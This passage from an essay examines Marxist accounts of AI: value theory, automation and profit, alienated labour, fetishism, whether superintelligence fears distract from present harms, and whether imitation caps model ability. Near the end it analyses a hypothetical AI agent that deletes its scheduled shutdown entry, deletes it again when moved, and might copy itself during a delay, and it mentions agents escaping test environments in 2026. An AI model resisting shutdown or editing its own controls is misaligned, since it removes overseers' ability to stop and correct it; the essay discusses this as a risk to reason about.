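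Capital, in Marx's sense, is wealth that its owner invests to end up with more. Humanity would be obsolete for capital if this cycle of investment and profit could continue without human workers, even if nobody built a machine that was hostile to people.

Many left-wing critics of AI were arguing nearly the opposite at the time. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, mentions Astra Taylor's essay "The Automation Charade", one of several works on the people who clean data and watch over systems that look automatic. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues agree that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers. But they think these critics underestimate the technology, because the people behind an AI system, data scientists as well as data cleaners, may be training their own replacements.

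The most radical part of their argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn to move from one field to another, as people do. AGI was a small part of AI research in 2019, and they counted only 45 projects worldwide, including DeepMind and OpenAI. They preferred "AGI" to "human-level machine intelligence", which makes the human mind the standard. They used DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to question whether creativity is exclusively human.

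The book doesn't predict a sudden end of work. Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that he expected a "slow tsunami". At first, drivers would ride along in convoys of automated trucks, and a shrinking call-centre staff would handle the calls an automatic answering service couldn't. He compared this to the reverse of primitive accumulation, Marx's term for the process that drove peasants off the land and into factory work. Over centuries, capital would push out the workforce it had once gathered. Long before that process was complete, he thought, workers would become "a labor force without force", still employed but easy to replace.

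### The dispute over the general intellect

The book mainly criticises other Marxists, who expected the general intellect to free workers. One group, post-operaismo, grew out of the Italian current of Alquati and Virno. Its members argued that as production comes to depend on knowledge, language and cooperation, workers carry the most important means of production in their heads and need an employer less and less.

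Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reply that this view reserves thinking for people. In the Fragment on Machines, Marx places the general intellect in machinery that capital owns, and they expect AI to enable that machinery to perceive and reason. They call AI the "means of cognition" and compare it to railways and electricity, which almost every business came to rely on. A company that can rent a chatbot to answer its customers doesn't need the conversational skills that were supposed to strengthen its workers. Free software, another source of hope, has also suited large firms, which use it to recruit programmers, attract users and get code without paying for it.

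Left accelerationism, the book's other target, is the view that socialists should speed up automation and detach it from capitalism. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason and Aaron Bastani have each written a version of it. In the future they envision, machines do most of the work and everybody shares the product. Dyer-Witheford answered in the interview that capital's command over workers and its ability to manage without them are what is actually accelerating. He recommended refusal instead, and pointed to strikes by gig workers and protests by technology workers.

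This reply works better against post-operaismo, which made a prediction about the power of workers, than against the accelerationists, who made a proposal. The fact that a few companies control AI now doesn't show that nobody else could ever run it. The book also argues that capitalist priorities are built into the machines, so a new owner would have to redesign them. That would make the accelerationists' plan harder, though not impossible.

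The politics of refusal also has a weakness. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If automation is gradually removing that need, each generation of workers has less leverage than the last, so refusal would have to succeed fairly soon.

### Kjøsen's capitalism without human beings

Kjøsen had been trying for some time to remove people from the centre of Marx's economics. *Human Material in the Communication of Capital* (Kjøsen, 2013) adopts capital's point of view and describes human beings as "programmable human matter" that helps value to circulate. In a thought experiment published in German in 2018, which appears in English in *Inhuman Power*, he asks whether capitalism could continue without any human beings.

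The experiment relies on Marx's distinction between labour and labour-power. Labour is the work itself, and labour-power is the capacity to work, which an employer buys for a day or a month. Profit is possible because a day's work can add more value than the employer pays for that day's labour-power. Marx defined labour-power as the mental and physical abilities in the "living personality" of a human being. Kjøsen asks whether Marx's theory requires labour-power to belong to humans.

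A machine would need to have labour-power before it could sell it. Labour-power is general, in that a weaver can learn to drive a van, whereas a loom can only weave. AI that does only one job therefore doesn't have labour-power, but AGI would.

Marx's worker has a particular social position as well as the ability to work. Workers own their labour-power and are free to sell it, and they must sell it because they own nothing else that would keep them alive. A firm that buys a robot doesn't pay it a wage, just as a farmer doesn't pay an ox. To count as a worker, a capable machine would also have to legally own its capacities and earn the money for its electricity, spare parts and repairs.

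The machine would also have to produce more value than it consumes in upkeep. If its daily upkeep takes 5 hours of labour to produce and it works for 20 hours, the employer gains 15 hours of surplus labour. The machine would spend its wages on that upkeep, so the economy would have customers as well as workers. Even the capitalist could be a machine, since Marx treated capitalists as the personification of capital, people whose role is to keep it growing. Humanity would then be, in the book's phrase, "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

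Kjøsen calls this position heterodox because Marx and nearly all later Marxists say that only human labour creates value. He keeps Marx's explanation of profit but drops the restriction to humans. The second condition, the worker's social position, is easy to overlook. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long summary of *Inhuman Power*, simplifies the book's argument and says that a machine that could perceive and think would become a source of surplus value. On Marx's definitions, however, a thinking machine that belongs to a firm is still equipment.

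The same condition makes the scenario improbable, because a firm that already owns a capable machine has no obvious reason to free it and start paying it. The thought experiment is still useful because it separates the ability to do human work from the position of a wage worker, a distinction Marx never had to make.

### Why other Marxists say machines only pass on value

The usual Marxist view is that a machine adds to its products only the labour that went into making the machine, a little at a time as it wears out. Suppose a sewing machine took 1,000 hours of labour to build and makes 10,000 shirts before it wears out. It passes on six minutes of labour to each shirt. An improved machine that took just as long to build but makes 100,000 shirts adds less value to each, only 36 seconds of labour. Marx called spending on equipment and materials constant capital because its value reappears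 in the product unchanged. He called spending on wages variable capital because the workers' labour adds more value than the wages cost.

In *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence*, Kaps (2026) applies this to current AI. A system that directs people around a warehouse makes their labour faster and easier to control, and one that recommends products helps to sell them sooner. Kaps says neither system creates value on its own, however advanced it is. It is harder to explain why human labour should differ from these systems in this respect.

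In his 1997 essay *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, George Caffentzis, an American philosopher close to the Italian tradition, argued that human labour is special because people can refuse to work. Workers may stop because they want higher pay, whereas an engine that stops has broken down. He ruled out skill as the explanation because of Turing machines, the abstract model of a computer, which can carry out any procedure that someone can state as exact rules. They could in principle take over mental work as well as manual work.

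Caffentzis's argument is attractive because it connects value with the conflict between employers and workers. However, it excludes only machines that can't refuse work, so an AGI that could turn down a job would satisfy his condition for creating value.

Ian Wright also looked for something that people can do and machines can't, in Cosmonaut Magazine's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021). He argued that machines can't in general act to change the level of profits, while humans can. This defence depends on what machines can do at the time. If an AI system found a cheaper way to run a factory without anyone's help, Wright would have to say that it created value or find another difference.

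*The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later article in Cosmonaut Magazine (2023), argues that Wright misread Marx. It points out that value is a specific economic concept for Marx, and that although he may refer to people's creative capacities, he doesn't use them to explain value. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power" and wrote that nature is as much a source of useful things as labour is.

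On the 2023 reading, no advance in AI could refute the theory, because no new ability could turn a firm's equipment into wage labour. This reading also makes an older objection more pressing. The post-Keynesian economist Steve Keen considers it arbitrary to assume that machines only transfer value, according to a letter about his work in Cosmonaut Magazine, *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022). Marx explains profit by the gap between what labour-power costs and what it yields in use. Keen thinks a machine can have a similar gap, since what it yields in use has no fixed relation to its price. A Marxist can reply that value measures how a society divides its labour among different products, so machines do not contribute to it. This reply is coherent, but it makes the claim that machines create no value nearly true by definition.

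### Automation and the rate of profit

With these terms, the rate of profit is what the owner gains as a fraction of what the owner spends:

rate of profit = s ÷ (c + v)

Here c is constant capital, v is variable capital and s is surplus value, the value that workers add beyond their wages. The table follows an industry that spends 100 in total and replaces more and more of its workers. In the first two rows the workers' surplus value equals their wages. Values are in units of labour time, and the output figures are only illustrative.

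| c | v | s | Rate of profit | Total value of output | Items made | Value per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 140 | 140 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 110 | 1,100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

In the last row, nobody works and surplus value is zero, but the industry makes about 71 times as many items as it did at the start.

Lower wages can't make up the difference indefinitely. In the second row, the workers add 20, of which 10 pays their wages and 10 is surplus. Even if they worked for nothing, s would rise only to 20, for a rate of profit of 20 ÷ 90, or about 22 per cent. Marx recognised forces that slow the fall, such as machines becoming cheaper to produce, which reduces c.

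Firms automate anyway because the first to do so makes an extra profit. It produces more cheaply than its rivals but can sell at nearly the old price until they catch up. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, treats this drive to automate as a separate force in capitalism, a "posthuman" dynamic that moves in one direction while struggles over wages rise and fall.

A single company without workers wouldn't contradict the theory. The Marxism Research Network quotes a passage from the third volume of *Capital* in which Marx discusses a capitalist who employs no workers. He thought such a capitalist would still profit from other people's unpaid labour, because investors move their money towards high returns until rates of profit roughly even out. Suppose a fully automated industry (c = 100, v = 0, s = 0) exists alongside the one in the first row of the table. Together they have spent 200 and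 produced a surplus of 40, so the average rate of profit is 20 per cent and each industry gets 20, even though the automated one created none of the surplus.

Caffentzis used this reasoning to argue that when one sector replaces workers with machines, another has to take on more workers. He pointed to the growth of service jobs since the 1980s. On this view, an AI company with very few employees depends on millions of people in kitchens, warehouses and care homes, even if it never deals with them. The link between sectors is plausible as accounting, but as a forecast it holds only if services stay hard to automate. If they also lose their workers, there is no surplus value left to share.

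Most economists reject the labour theory of value, and the prediction of zero profit depends on it. Suppose machines turn 100 tonnes of steel into 120 tonnes, including replacements for their own worn parts, without any human labour. In Marx's terms there is no surplus value, but the owner has 20 more tonnes of steel. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev concluded around 1900 that a fully automated economy of this kind could make a profit. Whether it would still be capitalist is partly a question of definition, since it would have owners and investment but no wages.

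### Creating value and having ability

Marx's theory of value doesn't limit what machines can do, even if it is correct. It concerns how much labour time a product represents, and a product can be very useful while representing almost none. Wild apples feed people although nobody worked to grow them. If a machine discovered a cure for cancer with no human help, the discovery might have no value in Marx's sense but would still cure patients.

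Kjøsen's thought experiment separates a machine's ability from the value it creates. It compares two identical machines that do the same work and use the same electricity. A firm owns one, while the other is legally free and works for a wage. On Kjøsen's version of the theory, the free machine creates surplus value and the owned one creates none. No performance test could tell them apart, because the difference lies in who owns them.

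A Marxist can't conclude that superintelligence is impossible from the premise that machines create no value. Superintelligence means a level of cognitive performance, which Marx's accounts don't measure. Labour-power does involve ability, since Kjøsen's machine needs general competence before it can work for a wage. But a machine can have that competence without having the social position of a worker. The owner of a superintelligent machine could use it to design weapons or manipulate an election without selling anything.

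The labour theory of value is also separate from the labour theory of automation. Pasquinelli observes that Marxists who explain automation through value usually leave its design unexplained, and he wants his own theory to explain it. Someone could accept his account of how machines get their design and reject Marx's account of profit, or the other way round.

Marx's theory might affect whether anyone pays for the machine. If automation reduces profits across the economy, investors may run out of money or interest before they build a superintelligence. This economic obstacle would be weak if a government wanted the machine for military reasons and didn't expect a profit.

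### Whether capital still needs people

Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, gives a Marxist reason to expect work to continue. Workers who lose their jobs to machines have to accept lower wages elsewhere, which gives employers less reason to buy more machines. If a robot costs £15 an hour and a worker £20, the employer buys the robot. But if unemployment pushes the wage down to £12, the next employer keeps the worker. Liu therefore thinks capitalism will produce badly paid work on a large scale rather than a world without work. The argument depends on robots staying fairly expensive, because if one costs £1 an hour, nobody can live on a wage low enough to compete with it.

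Early employment figures were mixed. Liu notes that the American labour force grew by 4 million between the end of 2022 and September 2024, the first two years of widespread generative AI. Over roughly the first of those years, the job site Indeed recorded 45 per cent fewer advertisements for software developers. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and Liu considers predictions premature.

Two Marxist works from 2026 give different reasons to doubt full replacement. Ly (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, argues that AI reorganises and hides human labour, including the unpaid work, such as raising children, that sustains the workforce. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, dismisses as propaganda the claim that developers might reach AGI by "scaling", or training bigger models with more data and computing power. Ly's argument usefully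 corrects the view that AI already runs by itself. It is less effective against *Inhuman Power*, which acknowledged in 2019 that AI depended on human data "for the moment" and argued that AI developers were trying to end that dependence.

Steinhoff has since described one way they are trying. *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (Steinhoff, 2022) examines data that is generated by a program rather than recorded from people. Companies want such data partly because the public and regulators increasingly resist surveillance. Steinhoff thinks the deeper attraction is that capitalism tends to remove people from every stage of the circuit of capital, which runs from money through production and sale to more money. For Pasquinelli, the automation of automation still starts from records of human activity. Steinhoff argues that firms can begin to automate that source as well by cutting data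 off from human subjects. He shows that companies are investing heavily in synthetic data, which is evidence that they want this independence, but not that they can achieve it.

Dyer-Witheford's recent work with Alessandra Mularoni is about the present, and studies the seven biggest American technology companies. *Diagrams of Cybernetic Circulation* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2025) argues that much of what these companies do is advertising, marketing and finance, not production. In Marx's theory such activities don't create value, but they help firms sell goods sooner and claim a share of the surplus. *Poor Circulation* (Sansom, 2026) notes that Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni also reject the idea that these companies have taken the economy beyond capitalism. They give environmental damage a central place, which answers Khreiche's complaint that *Inhuman Power* had treated it only briefly.

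Mason, one of the accelerationists, has moved a little closer to *Inhuman Power*. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, he looks back on his book *Postcapitalism* after ten years. He still believes in the alternative he proposed there, and says it doesn't require rapid progress in AI. But he now warns that the owners of digital technology will have more power over society than any monopolist or dictator of the past 200 years, "long before any machine out-thinks us". He also expects wages to lag behind productivity, so that people can't afford to buy what the economy produces.

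The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion to *Inhuman Power* without using Marx's theory of value. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that throughout history the rich have needed other people as workers and soldiers. If AI and robots can do both jobs, elites will have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income, and they may eventually see no reason for the rest of the population to exist. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. His reasoning means that the warning in *Inhuman Power* could be right even if the labour theory of value is wrong.

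Carvalho opens with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems and ends up ruling the country. He suggests that the yogurt stands for the people who will own AI, though most viewers would say it stands for AI itself. Dyer-Witheford and Steinhoff similarly use autonomy to mean capital's independence from workers, a purpose that a perfectly obedient machine would serve well. The autonomy claim is instead about the possibility that the machine might stop obeying its owners too.

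## Superintelligence described as alienated labour

Marx used the term alienated labour for work whose products become a power over the people who make them. Some critics of AI apply the term to superintelligence. They say the alien mind people fear is really the work of millions of people, which a few companies own and use against them. This might mean the fear is mistaken, but it might also explain how the thing people fear could come about.

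### A product that confronts its makers

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx started from what he considered an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. The employer owns the product and can spend the proceeds on more machines and more workers, so the workers' effort strengthens the person they have to bargain with. The product then confronts them as "a power independent of the producer". Marx compared this to religion, where he thought people put their powers into God and kept less for themselves. Musto points out in *Alienation Redux* that Marx was extending a problem from philosophy, religion and politics to the production of goods.

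Workers lose control of their work as well as its product, because they follow someone else's orders and would stop if they didn't need the money. Marx thought people differ from animals in making things freely and deliberately, even things they don't immediately need, and that wage labour reduces this ability to a way of staying alive. It also estranges workers from other people, especially from whoever owns what they make.

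An illustrator has lost her product in this sense if a company trains an image generator on her pictures and sells the results to her former clients. A freelancer who labels images for a few cents each, following someone else's instructions, has lost control of the activity as well as the product. But many of the people whose writing was used to train language models were not working for anyone when they wrote it. Someone who reviews films online for fun does so freely, and only the product becomes alien, years later, when a company copies the review. "Alienated labour" therefore describes some of the human work in a model much better than the rest.

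Marx argued that neither the gods nor nature had ever been the real masters of labour, so "only man himself can be this alien power over man". He concluded that if a product seems hostile to the workers, somebody else must be its master. This is useful to anyone reading about a threatening machine because it directs attention to the owner. But it is a weak argument that a machine could never be the hostile power itself, since Marx considered only gods, nature and human beings, and in 1844 had no reason to consider a product that pursues goals.

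### Why fetishism is more than an illusion

Marx, in *Capital*, added the idea of fetishism, which means treating a relation between people as if it were a property of a thing. In his example, a table is ordinary wood as a useful object, but once it is for sale it also has a value, which seems to belong to it as its weight does. According to Marx, the value reflects how the labour in the table compares with labour across the whole society, which nobody could discover by examining the wood. He took the term from religion, in which the products of the human brain "appear as independent beings endowed with life". Pilling (1980), in *Marx's ‘Capital’, Philosophy and Political Economy*, notes that fetishism got its own section only after the first edition of *Capital*, but considers it a key part of the whole theory.

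Marx thought that fetishism was more than an illusion, and that commodities would keep their power even after people understood it. He wrote that what producers do to one another through the market looks to them like the behaviour of things, "which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". Suppose a weaver borrows money to buy a loom when a length of cloth sells for 10 shillings. New mills open in another town, the price falls to 5 shillings, and she can't repay the loan. The price fell because of what other people did, although none of them meant to harm her. She could understand all this and still lose the loom. Marx compared the discovery that labour lies behind value to the discovery of the gases in air, which left the atmosphere unchanged.

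Fetishism is a mistake about where a power comes from. The power itself can be real, and Marx thought the power of dead labour over living labour was. *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864* explains that to turn money into capital, its owner must first buy people's capacity to work, and then the materials and tools they need. Capital therefore depends on workers from the start, even though they are the ones who take orders.

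A factory owner can command each of his workers while depending on all of them, because he hardly ever needs a particular one. If one of 100 equally productive workers leaves, the owner loses 1 per cent of his output until he finds a replacement, while the worker loses her entire income. If all 100 leave together, he loses all of it. Machines can strengthen his position. Marx began the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* with John Stuart Mill's doubt that mechanical inventions had lightened anybody's work. He replied that the owners' aim was a larger unpaid share of the working day, and never lighter work.

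AI depends on people, which critics of the AI industry sometimes find reassuring, but this dependence gives people power only if they can collectively withhold what they provide. The people who wrote a model's training data are far more scattered than a factory's workforce, and the AI company already has copies of their work.

Marx's idea of fetishism applies to AI only up to a point. He said that the value of commodities has "absolutely no connexion with their physical properties". A banknote, for example, buys bread only because people accept it. But a loom would weave just as fast for somebody who had never heard of money, and Marx wrote that there is nothing mysterious about a commodity's usefulness. A model's ability to write a working program is usefulness of this kind, so it isn't fetishism to believe that a model can write programs if it can. It would be fetishism to think that the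 ability doesn't depend on the people whose programs the model learned from, or that the company's profits follow from the mathematics.

### Two essays from 2026, and a similar view without Marx

*Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (Portella, 2026), an essay in the art magazine *e-flux journal*, describes language models as "layer upon layer of alienated labor". Portella means the labour of the underpaid workers who correct the models, many of them in poorer countries, and of the writers and artists whose work AI companies took. He thinks films such as *The Terminator* have taught people to fear a revolt of conscious machines, while the real danger is a handful of technology companies that own vast intellectual property and dream of total surveillance. To explain the fear, he draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who suggested that people fear robots because they only know how to treat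 machines as slaves.

Portella also considers what would happen if human-made algorithms "take over without ever waking up". He finds this more likely than a conscious machine, and suggests that it may have begun with the faulty automated systems that already trade shares, sort job applications and assist judges. This concedes a good deal to the people he criticises, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness. The remaining disagreement is about ability. Portella says that models can't reason in any meaningful sense and that progress is slowing, and he relies partly on the disappointing reception of GPT-5. OpenAI released that model ten months before his essay appeared, and developers have since produced much stronger ones.

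John Bellamy Foster's *The Fetishism of AI* (2026) uses another of Marx's terms, fetishism, for the belief that AI is pure computational logic and that nobody can stop its expansion or take it out of the hands of business. The essay appeared in May in *Monthly Review*, the American socialist magazine that Foster edits. He draws on Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of Southern California, who uses the term "enchanted determinism" for the view that AI is magical and yet can predict everyday life with certainty. Crawford traces AI back to lithium and cobalt mines and to piecework. Foster adds the case of workers in Kenya whom OpenAI's contractor paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse.

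Crawford calls the hope that AI will solve every problem and the fear that it is the greatest peril "metaphysical twins". Demos (2026), in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, pairs them in a similar way, with OpenAI's Sam Altman on one side and Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the other. Both outlooks assume that AI will become extremely powerful, but the fact that opponents share an assumption doesn't make it false. Two doctors who disagree about how to treat a tumour both assume that there is one, and a biopsy would be a better test of that assumption than pointing out that they share it.

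Foster doesn't always follow Marx's definition. He writes of "the theft by AI of all past intellectual labor", although companies did the copying. Blaming software for what its owners did is a small case of the fetishism he is attacking. He also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. Foster mocks Suleyman's enthusiasm but doesn't dispute the forecast, and goes on to explain what makes it possible. His objection is to who controls the technology, so it is consistent to call AI a fetish and expect it to be capable of most office work.

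Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans give a similar description without using Marx in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models give people a new way to use information that others have accumulated, as writing and printing did, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense a complicated society into something people can act on, much as prices do in Hayek's account.

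Both descriptions treat the machine as a record of other people's work rather than a mind. Farrell and his co-authors are more interested in how people use the record, while Marxists are more interested in who owns it. The *Science* article is easier to defend because readers can accept it without believing that companies exploited anyone, but it doesn't explain why the people whose work is in the record have so little say over it.

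Calling AI a social technology doesn't make it safe. Markets and bureaucracies are social technologies too, and both have ruined people without any particular person intending it. A model that runs in a loop with access to tools takes many steps that no person has chosen individually. In that respect it is more like an office that keeps processing cases than a printing press, which is a more comforting comparison because it prints only what somebody has set in type. Evans has since written about societies of AI agents, so he evidently doesn't rule out that a social technology can also act.

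### Whether the fear is a distraction

Some critics conclude that people who worry about superintelligence are focusing on the wrong problem. O'Sullivan argues this in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, though he isn't writing as a Marxist. He says that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from existing harms, such as the handheld devices that direct every movement of Amazon's warehouse workers. He adds that this talk benefits AI companies, because investors forgive their losses if they seem to be building humanity's last invention, and the companies can present themselves as the responsible people needed to look after a dangerous technology.

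O'Sullivan's evidence comes partly from regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination, but he says its strictest duties applied to very large models, including future ones. Britain set up a taskforce that concentrated on extreme risks. He also discusses Altman's dismissal in November 2023 by OpenAI's board, which doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than saving humanity. The episode suggests that a company's professed fears won't restrain it when a lot of money is at stake, but it isn't evidence for or against the fears themselves.

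A warning can be both profitable and true. Insurance companies benefit when people are afraid of fire, but the danger of fire is real. The warnings also don't all suit the industry. A company that wants to sell bigger models would not invent an argument for banning them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also calls the risk of extinction an "ideological distraction", but when he compares recent publications, he lists moratoriums as the policy that follows from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

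The claim about attention could still be right, since a regulator who spends time on future models has less time for warehouses. But concern about one danger doesn't have to reduce concern about the other, and O'Sullivan and El Louadi don't measure whether it does. The two causes can evidently have the same opponents, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and ended its provisions on civil rights and labour along with those on future models.

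The distraction argument also depends on the danger being unlikely or distant, since people are not distracted if they are looking at a danger that is likely and close. El Louadi tries to support this premise by saying that nobody had observed a machine improving itself without human direction, or a lethal failure of control, by November 2025. He also reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over part of that period, the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

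The test scores are poor evidence of slowing progress. The maximum score on MMLU is 100 per cent, so once a model reaches 90, later models can gain at most 10 more points, however much they improve. The absence of dangerous incidents was a better argument, but El Louadi was writing before AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. He got his premise from test results and incident records. He couldn't have got it from the description of AI as other people's labour, because that would be equally accurate for a weak system and a very strong one.

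### The socialist case for taking the risk seriously

The journalist Garrison Lovely agrees with much of this view of the AI companies but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 cover story for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, he wrote that an obedient AGI would be capitalists' ideal worker, because it would need no wages and couldn't join a union. Companies therefore have a strong reason to make their systems more capable and more independent, even if their own leaders say the result could be catastrophic. He criticised the left for leaving the subject to the industry.

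Lovely's argument partly concerns an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Suppose a company can earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model early without further tests, and that doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing the world $1,000 billion. The expected cost to the world is 1 per cent of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The company therefore expects to gain $2 billion by taking a risk that leaves everyone else much worse off.

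Competition makes this worse. A company that spends six months on tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and a more conscientious owner would face the same choice. O’Sullivan himself describes how each company says it must hurry because a less careful rival might get there first, so "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". He presents this reasoning as a bad excuse. It may be one, but it could also plausibly lead a company to build a dangerous system. Foster shows how much money is involved. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta increased their combined capital spending from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025.

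Critics of Lovely's article replied that capitalism is not the only system that takes such risks. The Soviet Union developed nuclear and biological weapons without private owners, and had serious accidents at Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a weapons plant. Lovely has since said he was describing the world as it is, not every possible economy. He still thinks companies are likely to pursue AGI more aggressively than governments, which also have to worry about stability and public support. This narrower claim is reasonable. Profit is a powerful cause of the present race, but a socialist government with a military rival could have reasons to join it too.

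Lovely also needs a premise about the technology, because competition can make people attempt something but can't ensure that they succeed. European princes competed to employ alchemists, but none of them got gold. If superintelligence is impossible, the race will waste a great deal of money and electricity. If it is possible, the race makes it likely that somebody will build one before they know how to control it. Marx's account of labour and ownership helps explain the race in either case, but it doesn't establish whether superintelligence is possible.

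### Restating "the system acts to avoid being shut down"

A claim from the debate about superintelligence can test this description: "The system acts to avoid being shut down." In a hypothetical case, a software company tells an AI agent to complete a large job overnight, but an engineer has scheduled the agent to stop at midnight. The agent has permission to edit files on the server, and it deletes the schedule entry so that it can finish the job.

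In the language of alienated labour, the sentence might become: "The stored work of millions of people, which a company owns and runs for profit, is operating in a way that prevents the company's own employee from stopping it." This is long-winded, but it mentions people whom the original leaves out.

The company is mainly responsible. Its managers chose how to train or configure the agent, let it edit the schedule and decided that nobody needed to watch it overnight. After an accident, they might say that the system did something unexpected. Marx's question about who is master of the object makes that excuse harder to accept, although a court would still have to decide what they could have foreseen. The millions of people whose work is in the model shouldn't be blamed, since they had no say in these decisions.

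The restatement also makes clear that the company gets paid for the finished job, while most of the people whose writing trained the model get nothing. Investors may even welcome signs of a powerful machine. New Left Review's *After AI* attributes the surge of investment in American technology companies partly to promises of a breakthrough in "post-human intelligence". A company might therefore have mixed feelings about an incident that makes its product look both dangerous and capable.

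Someone who knows only the original sentence would probably look for a technical remedy, such as moving the schedule to a computer the agent can't reach. The restatement suggests other remedies, including a law that makes the company pay for any damage or gives employees the right to stop a system without asking a manager. O'Sullivan wants workers to share in decisions about the software that manages them, and Foster wants society as a whole to control AI. O'Sullivan also suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. People who fear superintelligence could support both proposals, so on policy he is closer to them than his essay implies.

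Describing the model as alienated labour doesn't stop the agent from deleting the entry that would shut it down at noon, and gives no reason to change a prediction about whether it will still be running at five past twelve. To make that prediction, an engineer and a Marxist sociologist would both want to know which files the agent can edit, what behaviour its training rewarded and whether there is another off switch.

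The sociologist might object that "acts to avoid" already treats the machine as a person with a will. The sociologist and the engineer could agree to say instead that the agent deletes the entry and, if the engineer puts the schedule somewhere else, finds the new entry and deletes that too. This wording doesn't assume a will or a fear of death, but the engineer still has the same problem.

Whether anyone can stop the agent depends mostly on physical facts, such as who can reach the power supply and whether copies are running elsewhere, but ownership has more influence on whether anyone will try. Lovely argues that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. If a shutdown would cost a company $50 million a day, its managers have a reason to wait for more evidence,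 and the agent could use the delay to copy itself. The restated sentence makes this danger easier to see than the original.

The remedies could also change what companies build later, since a company that had to pay for the damage its agents caused might give new agents fewer permissions and train them to accept interruption. The next agent might then leave the schedule alone, either because of its training or because it couldn't access the file.

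## Whether learning from human work limits a system to human ability

An agent made from other people's work would be much less of a threat if it could never do anything those people couldn't. Pasquinelli's statement that AI mechanises the "average intelligence" of a society implies such a limit. This is the easiest part of his case to test, because it predicts how well machines will perform and is false if a system that learned from people does better than they do.

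### What a language model averages

If a deer jumps into the road and half of all drivers swerve left while the other half swerve right, their average steering is straight ahead, into the deer. A language model would give "left" and "right" a probability of about 0.5 each and pick one instead of averaging them. It estimates p(y | x), the probability of a continuation y given the preceding text x, so it is less likely to call Sydney the capital of Australia after a passage from a geography textbook.

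A model could still be average in its performance, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove something close to the ceiling claim. They imagine k experts, with every question going to one of them at random, and a model that learns to imitate their answers perfectly. Its answers then follow the distribution

p(y | x) = [p₁(y | x) + … + pₖ(y | x)] ÷ k

where p₁ describes the first expert's answers, p₂ the second's, and so on. If the model draws its answers from this distribution, its expected score is the mean of the experts' scores. Three experts who score 50, 60 and 70 produce an imitator that scores 60. A mean can't be larger than the largest number in it, so this model can't beat the best expert, however much data it has.

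Pasquinelli would be right about such a machine. But in a real library, who answers which question isn't random, since doctors write most of the medical texts. The proof also holds only if the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do, and developers can change that with a setting called the temperature. The higher the temperature, the more often the model gives unlikely answers. Near zero, it almost always gives the most probable one, which amounts to a vote among the people it learned from.

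### When a majority beats its members

Condorcet's calculation about advisers shows when such a vote helps. If three advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8 per cent of the time.

Shared mistakes cancel this gain, and voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are trick questions, and each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on the easy ones but only 30 per cent of the time on the trick ones. Each judge still scores 60 per cent overall.

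| Questions | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 97.2% |
| Trick half | 30% | 21.6% |
| All | 60% | 59.4% |

A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is more common, even when that answer is a popular misconception. A model that always gives the most probable answer has the same weakness. It can outdo the people it learned from where they make scattered mistakes, but not where most of them believe the same wrong thing.

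### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess website that gives every player a rating. From about a billion games played in 2023, they made three training sets by discarding games with players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each set, they trained a model of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving it the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

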